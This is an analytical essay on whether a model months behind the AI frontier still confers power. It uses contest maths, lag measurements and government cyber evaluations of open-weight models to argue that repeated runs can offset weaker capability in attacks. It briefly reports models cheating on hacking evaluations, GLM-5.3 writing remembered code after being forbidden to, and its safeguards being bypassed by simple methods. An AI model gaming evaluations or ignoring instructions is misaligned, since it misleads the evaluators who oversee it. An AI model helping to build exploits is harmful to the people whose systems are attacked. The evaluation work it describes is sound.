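# Does the second-best AI still confer power? Relative and absolute capability

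## The claim that power goes to the best AI, and how a lead is measured

Governments and companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and many of them assume that power will go to whoever directs the best system. That assumption is about *relative capability*, which is how far a system is ahead of or behind its competitors. Every system also has an *absolute capability*, which is what it can do regardless of what its competitors can do. A model that trails the leader by six months can do roughly what the leader could do six months ago. If that was enough to translate a contract or write a working payroll program, it is still enough today. But in activities such as trading against a rival or fighting one, the trailing model may lose to the current leader.

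*Frontier models* are the most capable models at a given time. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier and contrasts them with a changing group of dozens of Chinese companies. Many of the Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. The *lag* is the time a follower takes to reach a level of capability after the leader has reached it.

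### The claim, and the case for "good enough"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its strongest form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Bostrom argues that whether any project gets one depends on how far ahead the leader is and how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes days or weeks, almost any lead is enough, because the leader completes it before the next project has begun it. If it takes decades, others have time to copy, buy or steal what the leader has, and several projects probably complete it at about the same time.

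Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of only months could be decisive, because AI that does AI research might squeeze many years of progress into one. He compared such a lead to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with weapons a generation ahead routed a large Iraqi army in about 100 hours of ground fighting.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, applies the claim to the United States and China. Anthropic wants tighter American controls on chip exports and action against *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of a more capable one. It thinks these measures together might give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. *2028* names four fronts of competition (model intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad and political resilience).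 It ranks intelligence first, partly because a government whose model becomes good at finding software flaws or coordinating swarms of vehicles can field that ability in weeks. Anthropic would gain from restrictions on its competitors, so the paper's reasoning deserves more attention than its conclusion.

The same paper concedes that China could more than make up for its weaker models by putting near-frontier systems to work faster than its rivals and selling cheap ones around the world. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese models are still a few months behind, but democracies get no security advantage from having built the technology first. Anthropic therefore expects a lead of a year or two to matter a great deal and one of a few months to matter rather little, which is a narrower position than "the best model wins".

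Others go further and say that many uses of AI need only a good-enough system. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* expects China to be strongest in applications, as it already is in much of advanced manufacturing, and describes a strategy that some observers call "fast follow". Some developers' choices fit this view. According to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, the most-used model on OpenRouter in the 30 days to early October was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with about 85 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process). OpenRouter offers developers many companies' models, so they could have picked a frontier model and mostly did not. But these developers are people who shop around, and Anthropic notes that large businesses have been slower to take up Chinese open-weight models than closed frontier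 ones.

### Threshold, diminishing returns, contest

Both sides can be right about different activities, because results depend on capability in different ways.

Some tasks have a *threshold effect*, meaning that a system is of little use below some level of capability and very useful above it. A bank can't use a program that misreads one in ten handwritten cheques, but one that misreads one in a million is good enough, even if another bank's program misreads only one in two million. On a task like this, a follower is at a disadvantage only for the months before its model passes the threshold.

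With *diminishing returns*, each gain in capability adds less to the result than the one before. A decent model summarizes a long report much better than a poor one, but an excellent model does so only slightly better than a very good one. The leader keeps an edge for as long as it leads, but that edge shrinks.

In a *contest* the result depends on the rival. Economists who study lobbying, lawsuits and wars often describe the chance of winning with a ratio formula, which Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980:

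p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Here x and y are the strengths of the two sides, p is the chance that the side with strength x wins, and m sets how decisive an edge in strength is. The odds, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, are (x/y)^m. Suppose one side is 10% stronger, so x/y = 1.1. At m = 1 its odds are 1.1 to 1, and it wins about 52% of the time. At m = 10 the odds are 1.1^10, or 2.6 to 1, and it wins 72% of the time. At m = 50 the odds are 117 to 1, and it wins 99% of the time.

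In a lottery, m is exactly 1, so a player with 10% more tickets than the only other player has a 52% chance of winning. In a sprint, m is very high, because a runner who is 10% faster than the other wins practically every race. Much of the disagreement about AI and power is about m, though people usually don't say so. Each side's strength also has to include its money, hardware, people and geography as well as its AI model. If a 10% better model makes its owner only 1% stronger overall, then even at m = 10 the owner wins just 52% of the time.

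The formula leaves out draws, which can matter a good deal, most clearly in top-level computer chess. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, its program AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish 155 times, lost 6 times and drew the other 839 games. AlphaZero was clearly stronger, but once both players avoid losing mistakes, extra strength wins few additional games. A weaker engine can therefore be enough for a side that only needs to avoid defeat. Organisers of engine tournaments now start games from lopsided positions so that fewer end in draws.

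### Points and months

To measure a lead, an evaluator first has to put different models on one scale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), borrows a method from school examinations, with models as the students and test tasks as the questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

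A computer then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, or standard tests. Substituting x^m for e^θ and y^m for e^δ gives the contest formula again, with the task as the opponent. CAISI sets the scale so that every 200 additional points triple a model's odds of solving a given task.

On that scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model of April 2026, scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of success by 3^2.3, or about 12.5, which matters much more on hard tasks than on easy ones. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. On one that V4 already solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99.6%, and few users would notice the difference. CAISI's separate tests show the same pattern. GPT-5.5 scored 100% and V4 scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics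 problems, but they scored 78% and 44% on rewriting software tools in another programming language.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks in a similar way into its Epoch Capabilities Index. A lead on this index can be measured in points or in time. The lead in points is the difference between the best model's score and the follower's best score on a given day. The lead in time is how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current score. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of about three months and 7 points since January 2023, with a wide margin of error (1.1 to 5.3 months, 0 to 14 points), and had sometimes caught up entirely. For January to May 2026, it found a gap of four months and 8 points.

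A gap measured in points need not match the same gap measured in months. Epoch AI's trend line shows the frontier rising 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points should equal nearly seven months rather than four. Most of the difference comes from a rule about ties. Epoch AI recalculates its index many times on random resamples of the test results, and it treats an open model as level with an older frontier model if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. If it required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the gap would be six months instead of four.

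The measures can diverge even without such rules. When a leader releases a much stronger model, the gap in points jumps that day, but the gap in months stays the same because the follower still matches the frontier of the same past date. If the frontier starts to rise twice as fast, a constant six-month lag eventually equals twice as many points.

The number of months since the leader was at the follower's present level also doesn't show how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated both for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. On Epoch AI's index, K3 matched the frontier of 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. scaling01 also projected when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced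 in April. The central projections for the two fastest-improving Chinese companies were 8.6 and 8.8 months after that announcement. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, K3 matched the frontier of only about 1.5 months earlier. More than half of that index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, and scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability.

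### The United States and China

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. Estimates from the autumn of 2026 vary widely. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, quoted the China scholar Samm Sacks calling the gap "narrow and fragile". In October, China Daily put the gap at around 3% and quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the lag at two to three months. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. This describes what may happen, so it does not strictly contradict the other estimates.

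China Daily's 3% figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of Bloomberg. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), on the trade site ChinaTechNews, reported the same analysts' earlier figures of 9% for May and 6% for June. China Daily doesn't give the scale behind its percentage, and nobody can convert such a number into a lead in months.

The other widely repeated figure, a gap of 2.7% in March, comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (ciw.news, 2026) gives the scores behind it, which come from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464. Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only differences matter, and a difference of 39 points means that voters should prefer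 the American model about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every score would not change that 56%, but it would reduce the percentage gap to 1.6%. A small percentage gap on this scale is therefore not evidence of a small lead, although a 56% preference rate is a modest lead.

The choice of tests matters even more. V4 matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, but it was about eight months behind on CAISI's tests. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, but it fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, and the list included tasks that DeepSeek could not have practised on. Epoch AI has also noticed that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Eight months probably overstates China's lag, because V4 was not the best Chinese model on every scale. Moonshot's Kimi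 K2.6, released four days earlier, scored higher on Epoch AI's index, and the release dates of the frontier models just above and below it imply a lag of five to six and a half months.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two narrower results from the autumn. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months in reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly, and by six to seven months in hacking. The better-documented measurements of 2026 suggest a lag of between four and eight months. Claims of near-parity are based mostly on public tests and on percentages.

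The follower keeps up partly by relying on the leader. Chinese companies are short of computing power and have to use what they have more efficiently. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Chinese companies also draw on American work through smuggled chips, distillation and the everyday use of American models in research. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, conclude that the figure to look for is the gap that would remain if American companies slowed down. If much of the follower's progress depends on the leader, the follower would slow down too, and today's lag would be a poor guide to that gap.

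All of these measurements cover models that their makers have released or at least described in public, and the leading laboratories have others. As scaling01 points out, Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview, possibly not the final one, from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April, for selected partners only, and released Claude Fable 5, its closest publicly available relative, on 9 June. The gap between internal use and general release was 15 weeks, almost as long as the four-month gap that Epoch AI measured between open and closed models. Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models, which would offset some of this. In July scaling01 suspected that K3 looked so close to the frontier because American companies were holding back their strongest systems. By mid-September, ABC News reported, K3 had dropped from third to ninth in Artificial Analysis's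 ranking, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. A fall like that would be expected if scaling01 was right, though two months of ordinary progress would have caused some of it anyway.

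## Hacking tests: what a lag of a few months means in practice

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well AI models can hack since 2023. The best results have always come from closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, was its first public estimate of how far the leading open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI used short tasks that each test a particular skill, and long attacks that require a model to get many steps right in a row. The open-weight models were further behind on the long attacks.

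### Short tasks and a long attack

AISI sorted its 70 short tasks by the expertise normally needed to solve them. Eighteen suit a technically trained person who knows little about security, 25 suit a specialist with one to three years' experience, 19 need three to ten years and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

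For the long attack, AISI used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best hacking models even then. AISI's overall estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag fits GLM-5.2, but V4 was more than seven months behind on this test.

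AISI gives the network less weight than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't carry out a long plan. In *Import AI 465*, Clark leans towards a general weakness, writing that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalize less well than closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the security company Irregular describes a similar pattern in AI models generally. Its *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes.

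AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, when the leading model can handle tasks that take an expert an hour, a model four months behind can handle tasks of about 33 minutes, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks of about 21 minutes. The lag is a real disadvantage, but a model that can do half an hour of expert work is still useful to whoever runs it.

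In April 2026, two leading models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than this trend predicted. AISI warned that its July estimate did not show whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

### Kimi K3: a third of the marks and no complete exploits

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared in July, a week after Moonshot announced the model. Besides The Last Ones, the two institutes used a public benchmark that *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) had introduced in May. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. A model receives a description of each flaw and the official fix, and has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack.

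Lee and Brumley divide an exploit into 16 milestones in five groups, rather than marking it only as a success or a failure. A model must first reach the faulty code, then make it misbehave, gain limited control inside V8's protective "sandbox", escape the sandbox, and finally take full control, which means running any code the attacker chooses.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
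| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws that gave full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | none reported | 1 in 10 | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

The American average of 76% and GLM-5.2's zero come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which covers the same assessment. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the American models are unnamed, so outsiders can't work out how many months this gap represents.

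K3's ExploitBench score was about two-fifths of the American average, but it never achieved full control. Partial exploits are almost useless to most attackers. An exploit that only crashes a browser tab is a nuisance, and one that stays inside the sandbox can't reach most of the computer. A skilled person might be able to finish a partial exploit, and Lee and Brumley note that defenders can use partial results to decide which flaws to fix first. But an attacker who relies on the model to do the whole job gains very little until it can achieve full control.

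The benchmark's first results, from May, show one model's relative lead over another growing through the stages of an attack. All nine models in the study reached the faulty code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws. Mythos Preview then made the code misbehave on 37 flaws, compared with 24 for Claude Opus 4.7, which was publicly available. It gained limited control on 35, compared with 12 for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview got out of the sandbox on 21 flaws and took full control on 18, while Opus 4.7 did neither on any flaw. Both models are Anthropic's, so a gap like this can exist within a single company.

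The Last Ones also magnifies small differences. Suppose a model has the same probability q of completing each of the 32 steps, and a run ends at the first step it fails. Its chance of completing the whole attack is then q^32. With q = 98.9% it finishes 70% of its runs, and with q = 93.1% it finishes 10%. A gap of about six percentage points on each step becomes a gap of 60 points on the whole attack. The steps are not equally hard, though. If they were, K3 would have reached step 12 on average with q = 93.1%, but it reached step 17.

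Ten runs is also a small sample, so one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average step is stronger evidence that K3 was well behind, and the ExploitBench results support the same conclusion.

### The follower finishes the attack

K3's single complete run can also support the opposite conclusion. Mythos Preview became the first AI system to finish The Last Ones in the spring, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. K3, an open-weight model announced a little over three months after Mythos Preview, has now completed the same attack. Moonshot has since released K3's weights, TechInformed reported, and nobody can recall the copies.

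UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, if someone directs it and gives it access to the network. Many real organisations have systems like that. An attacker targeting one of them needs a model that can complete the attack at least some of the time, and may be able to keep trying after several failures. That attacker has much less reason to care that an American model would have completed 7 runs in 10.

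Open-weight models passed other thresholds in the same months, according to tests by Irregular. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model had completed any of the attacks in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which have several dependent stages. Closed models began to do so in early 2026, and *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to succeed. GLM-5.2 had often completed an early stage but never a whole scenario. On FrontierCyber, a harder Irregular test in which models look for flaws in real targets, K3 made progress but had no confirmed successes.

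Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August, completed 3 of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen closed models make similar progress, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 was also the first to complete a scenario, K3 completed one about seven months later.

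By the autumn, open-weight models could also build complete exploits. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could do this on its own, an ability they regard as what first set Mythos Preview apart. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in a test on real software. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Each attack used a flaw whose fix Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, who could have lost files and saved passwords just by opening the wrong web page. ExploitBench uses a different browser and a different test, so these results are not directly comparable with K3's zero. They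 do show that open-weight models remained unable to build complete exploits for only about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3 passed that threshold but still trailed the best closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index that covers only hacking. In October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on this index and matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That lag is longer than the four months Epoch AI found for general ability in the first part of 2026.

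The Decoder suggests why followers might be weaker at hacking than at other things. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few good examples of hacking. This explanation fits K3's results, but it depends on the accusation being true. Clark offers a simpler explanation, that Moonshot may have tuned K3 to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make its general ability look better than it is. If The Decoder is right, a leader can lengthen the lag in a field by having its models refuse questions about it.

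The latest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones, it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which represents the closed frontier of June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. The lag is four months to the model's release and five to the release of its weights. Moonshot had tried to limit the model's hacking skills by cutting hacking data before it released the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

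AISI judges that the gap has "broadly held" since July while openly available models have become more capable. Defenders therefore face a growing danger even when the lag is steady. In June, the best open-weight model usually stalled a third of the way through an undefended network. By November, the new best open-weight model could match a recent frontier model on better-protected networks.

### Do the tests measure the right thing?

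Evaluators limit how many tokens a model may use, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found higher success rates with larger budgets. The follower might therefore be slower rather than less able, and a patient attacker could then do without the leader's model. Two results count against this. When AISI raised the limit on short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models as before. Lee and Brumley found that models stalled on ExploitBench with very different amounts of their budget left. If they had been short of budget, they would mostly have failed at the limit. Higher limits might also widen the gap, since AISI finds that recent models gain the most from them.

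Another objection is that AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and it accepts that its results probably understate them slightly. Lee and Brumley did try to help models. Prompts in the middle of a task raised the number of flaws on which Kimi K2.6 gained limited control from 0 to 3, and GPT-5.5's from 13 to 22, but lowered that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 8. OpenAI's own coding software helped GPT-5.5 to full control of one target, but no form of help brought a model close to Mythos Preview's 18. These were light forms of help, though. Anyone with the weights of an open model can retrain it specifically for hacking, and a well-funded attacker probably would, so the true gap could be smaller than the tests suggest.

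The Last Ones is also easier than a real network. It has no defenders or security software, it doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure there was a path to the end. Success mostly depends on whether a model reaches a certain level of skill. On a defended network, success depends more on outdoing the defenses, and a slow or clumsy attacker may lose access before it finishes. K3's success rate of 1 run in 10 could easily fall to zero there. The leaders' success rate would probably fall too, and nobody can tell from The Last Ones which would fall more. In AISI's December tests, K3.1 Pro kept up with Mythos 5 despite stronger security, which partly addresses the concern that K3 would fall further behind.

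Some successes may reflect memory more than skill. In a separate Irregular test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec reports that code remembered from training played a part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model repeatedly wrote out remembered code even when Irregular forbade it. Closed models also draw on remembered code, and a July post on AISI's *Blog* reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Such scores may overstate how well any of these models would do against private software, and they don't clearly favour open or closed models.

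The last objection concerns who can use the leader's ability. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with safeguards off to measure the most they could do, but the public gets these models with safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but the same methods never worked on the protected Claude models.

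The institutes' comparison is the right one for Anthropic, OpenAI or a government with special access, because they can use the full model. Criminals usually can't, so the best hacking model available to them may well be an open-weight one that is half a year behind the frontier. Against criminals, the leader's head start matters mainly because it gives defenders time to fix flaws before anyone can exploit them with such a model.

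## Running a weaker model more often, or in greater numbers

A model that completes an attack once in ten runs is much more useful to someone who can run it fifty times than to someone who can run it once. People with a weaker model can try to make up the difference by using more *inference compute*, the computing power used to run a trained model rather than to train it. They can let the model reason about a problem for longer, run it many times and keep the best result, or divide the work among several *agents*, which are copies of a model that act on their own over many steps.

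### Twelve runs for one

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 finished 1 run in 10 and the best American model finished 7 in 10. With p = 0.1, eleven runs give a 69% chance of at least one success and twelve runs give 72%. Twelve runs of the weaker model therefore match one run of the stronger model.

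Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run on one of its networks at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, a user can buy fewer than two GLM-5.2 runs but about 71 V4 runs. With 71 runs, V4 would need to succeed only 1.7% of the time to have a 70% chance of at least one success. But if its chance of success on each run is zero, more runs won't help.

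We can't tell from a handful of failures which of these is true. A model with a 1.7% success rate fails ten times in a row 84% of the time, so we would expect ten straight failures whether the model succeeds rarely or can't succeed at all.

The cheaper model is the better buy on tasks that both models can do. On short hacking tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 cost 28 cents. In the same kind of comparison, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These are list prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ. Anthropic presumably pays less to run its own models than its customers do, which would make the gap smaller for Anthropic than for its customers.

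### The experiments of 2024

The idea of beating a better model with more attempts became popular in 2024. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

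Running the weaker model more often was also cheaper. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total. One attempt per problem with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

However, the formula predicts a much faster rise. If the DeepSeek model had a 15.9% chance on every problem, five attempts would have fixed 58% of them. It actually needed 250 attempts to fix 56%. This is probably because p varies a lot between problems. The model fixes some faults almost every time and others almost never, and extra attempts add little in either case. Its failures are correlated, because whatever caused the first attempt to fail usually causes the next to fail too.

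The same thing could happen with hacking. Suppose a model succeeds in half its runs on one company network in five and never succeeds on the others, so its average success rate is 10%. Twelve runs at each network would get it into 20% of them, rather than the 72% expected if every run had a 10% chance. Brown and colleagues saw an extreme case with Pythia, a family of small open models. They gave each model 10,000 attempts at each of several competitive programming problems, and none solved a single problem.

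This approach also requires a way to recognise the right answer. Software tests provided one on SWE-bench Lite, though for 11.3% of the problems the tests could give different results for the same fix. Mathematics word problems have no such test. When Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered each problem 100 times, at least one answer was correct for 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 attempts this rose to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the correct answers with majority votes and with a second model trained to score answers, but their success rate stayed near 41% however many answers they had to choose from.

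Repeated attempts work well for hacking because an attacker can usually tell whether an exploit worked. They are less useful for military plans or negotiating positions, since nobody can tell which of a hundred drafts is best before using one.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked how much inference compute can replace training compute. They compared a small Google model with one about 14 times larger on competition mathematics for high-school students, and gave both the same total amount of computing. Training a model with N parameters on D_train tokens takes about 6 × N × D_train operations, and generating D_use tokens with it takes about 2 × N × D_use. A model M times larger multiplies both costs by M. If the developer keeps the small model and spends the same total on running it, its inference compute can rise by a factor of

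M + 3(M − 1) × D_train / D_use

With M = 14, a model can use about 258 times as much compute on each answer if it generates only 0.16 tokens in use for every training token, but only about 16 times as much if it is heavily used and generates 22 tokens for every training token.

The small model with extra inference generally beat the large one on easy and medium questions, especially when use was light. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little, and the larger model was the better use of resources. The comparison gave the small model an important advantage, because the large one had to answer without extra inference, which a real leader would use.

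In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord turns results like these into a rule of thumb. He writes that ten times as much inference compute often improves results as much as 3 to 10 times as much training compute. He suggests counting each tenfold increase in inference compute as about a fivefold increase in training compute (0.7 orders of magnitude).

By that rule, a short lag seems easy to close. If the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, as it did from 2020 to 2024, a follower six months behind has 2.2 times less training compute and needs about 3.2 times as much inference to make up for it. The follower would need more than this in practice, because the leader's algorithms also improve over those six months. Ord also warns that many ways of using more inference reach a plateau, beyond which adding more doesn't help.

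### Where the gains stop

The largest recent test of this is AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with token budgets well above the usual ones. On five of the benchmarks, it also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that together used the same number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Gain from raising the usual budget (points) | One long run | Ten short runs |
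|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The last column counts a problem as solved if any of the ten runs solved it, so a user would get these results only if they could pick out the correct run. The FrontierMath figures cover only 12 problems, but the differences between benchmarks are large. Asking a weaker model ten times can help a good deal on exam questions, but much less on software engineering, where each attempt needs a long run to make progress.

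Models often started repeating answers before they ran out of tokens. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 92% to 100% of runs without feedback on whether answers were right ended because the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where letting a model submit further answers added 25 points if it was told whether each one was right, and 9 points if it wasn't.

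Larger budgets also tend to help the better model more. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably at high budgets. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's progress levelled off early in the attack, while Claude Mythos Preview's levelled off near the end. V4 didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, so running it 71 times, for the price of one Opus run, would probably have helped very little.

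Below the plateau, models make more progress when they use more tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in tokens brought roughly the same additional progress, and going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. But each new generation of models also did better than the last with the same number of tokens. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

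Two other studies show how much the result depends on the model and the task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger token budget barely improved one model's performance on *Cybench*, a collection of hacking exercises. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that models improved on Cybench as their budgets rose, although unevenly. Larger budgets brought no meaningful improvement on a second benchmark, in which agents investigate attacks as a company's security analysts would. If this difference holds more widely, cheap inference helps attackers more than the people who investigate attacks. However, the comparison rests on one benchmark for each side, and finding flaws in one's own software is a defensive task that is much more like Cybench.

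### Long tasks, and failures that alert the target

Repeated attempts help much more when a model can retry a single step than when it has to start again. The model in the earlier example completes each of 32 equally hard steps 93.1% of the time, so it finishes 10% of its runs. Two complete runs raise its chance of finishing at least once to 19%. Two tries at each step raise its chance of completing a step to 99.5%, and its chance of finishing the whole attack to 86%.

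The model gets this benefit only if it notices that a step has failed and can undo the damage. If it doesn't notice, the error carries over into everything it does next, so extending the same run doesn't help. Retries also don't help with a step the model doesn't know how to do, which may be why GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones.

On a defended network, a failure can also cost the attacker its access. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign. An attacker who keeps trying until it either succeeds or gets locked out then succeeds with probability

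p / (p + d(1 − p))

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Model that succeeds 1 time in 10 | Model that succeeds 7 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% | 96% |
| 50% | 18% | 82% |
| 100% | 10% | 70% |

If failures have no consequences, a patient attacker does as well with the weaker model as with the stronger one. Even a 10% risk of being locked out restores much of the stronger model's advantage, and no amount of inference compute makes up for it.

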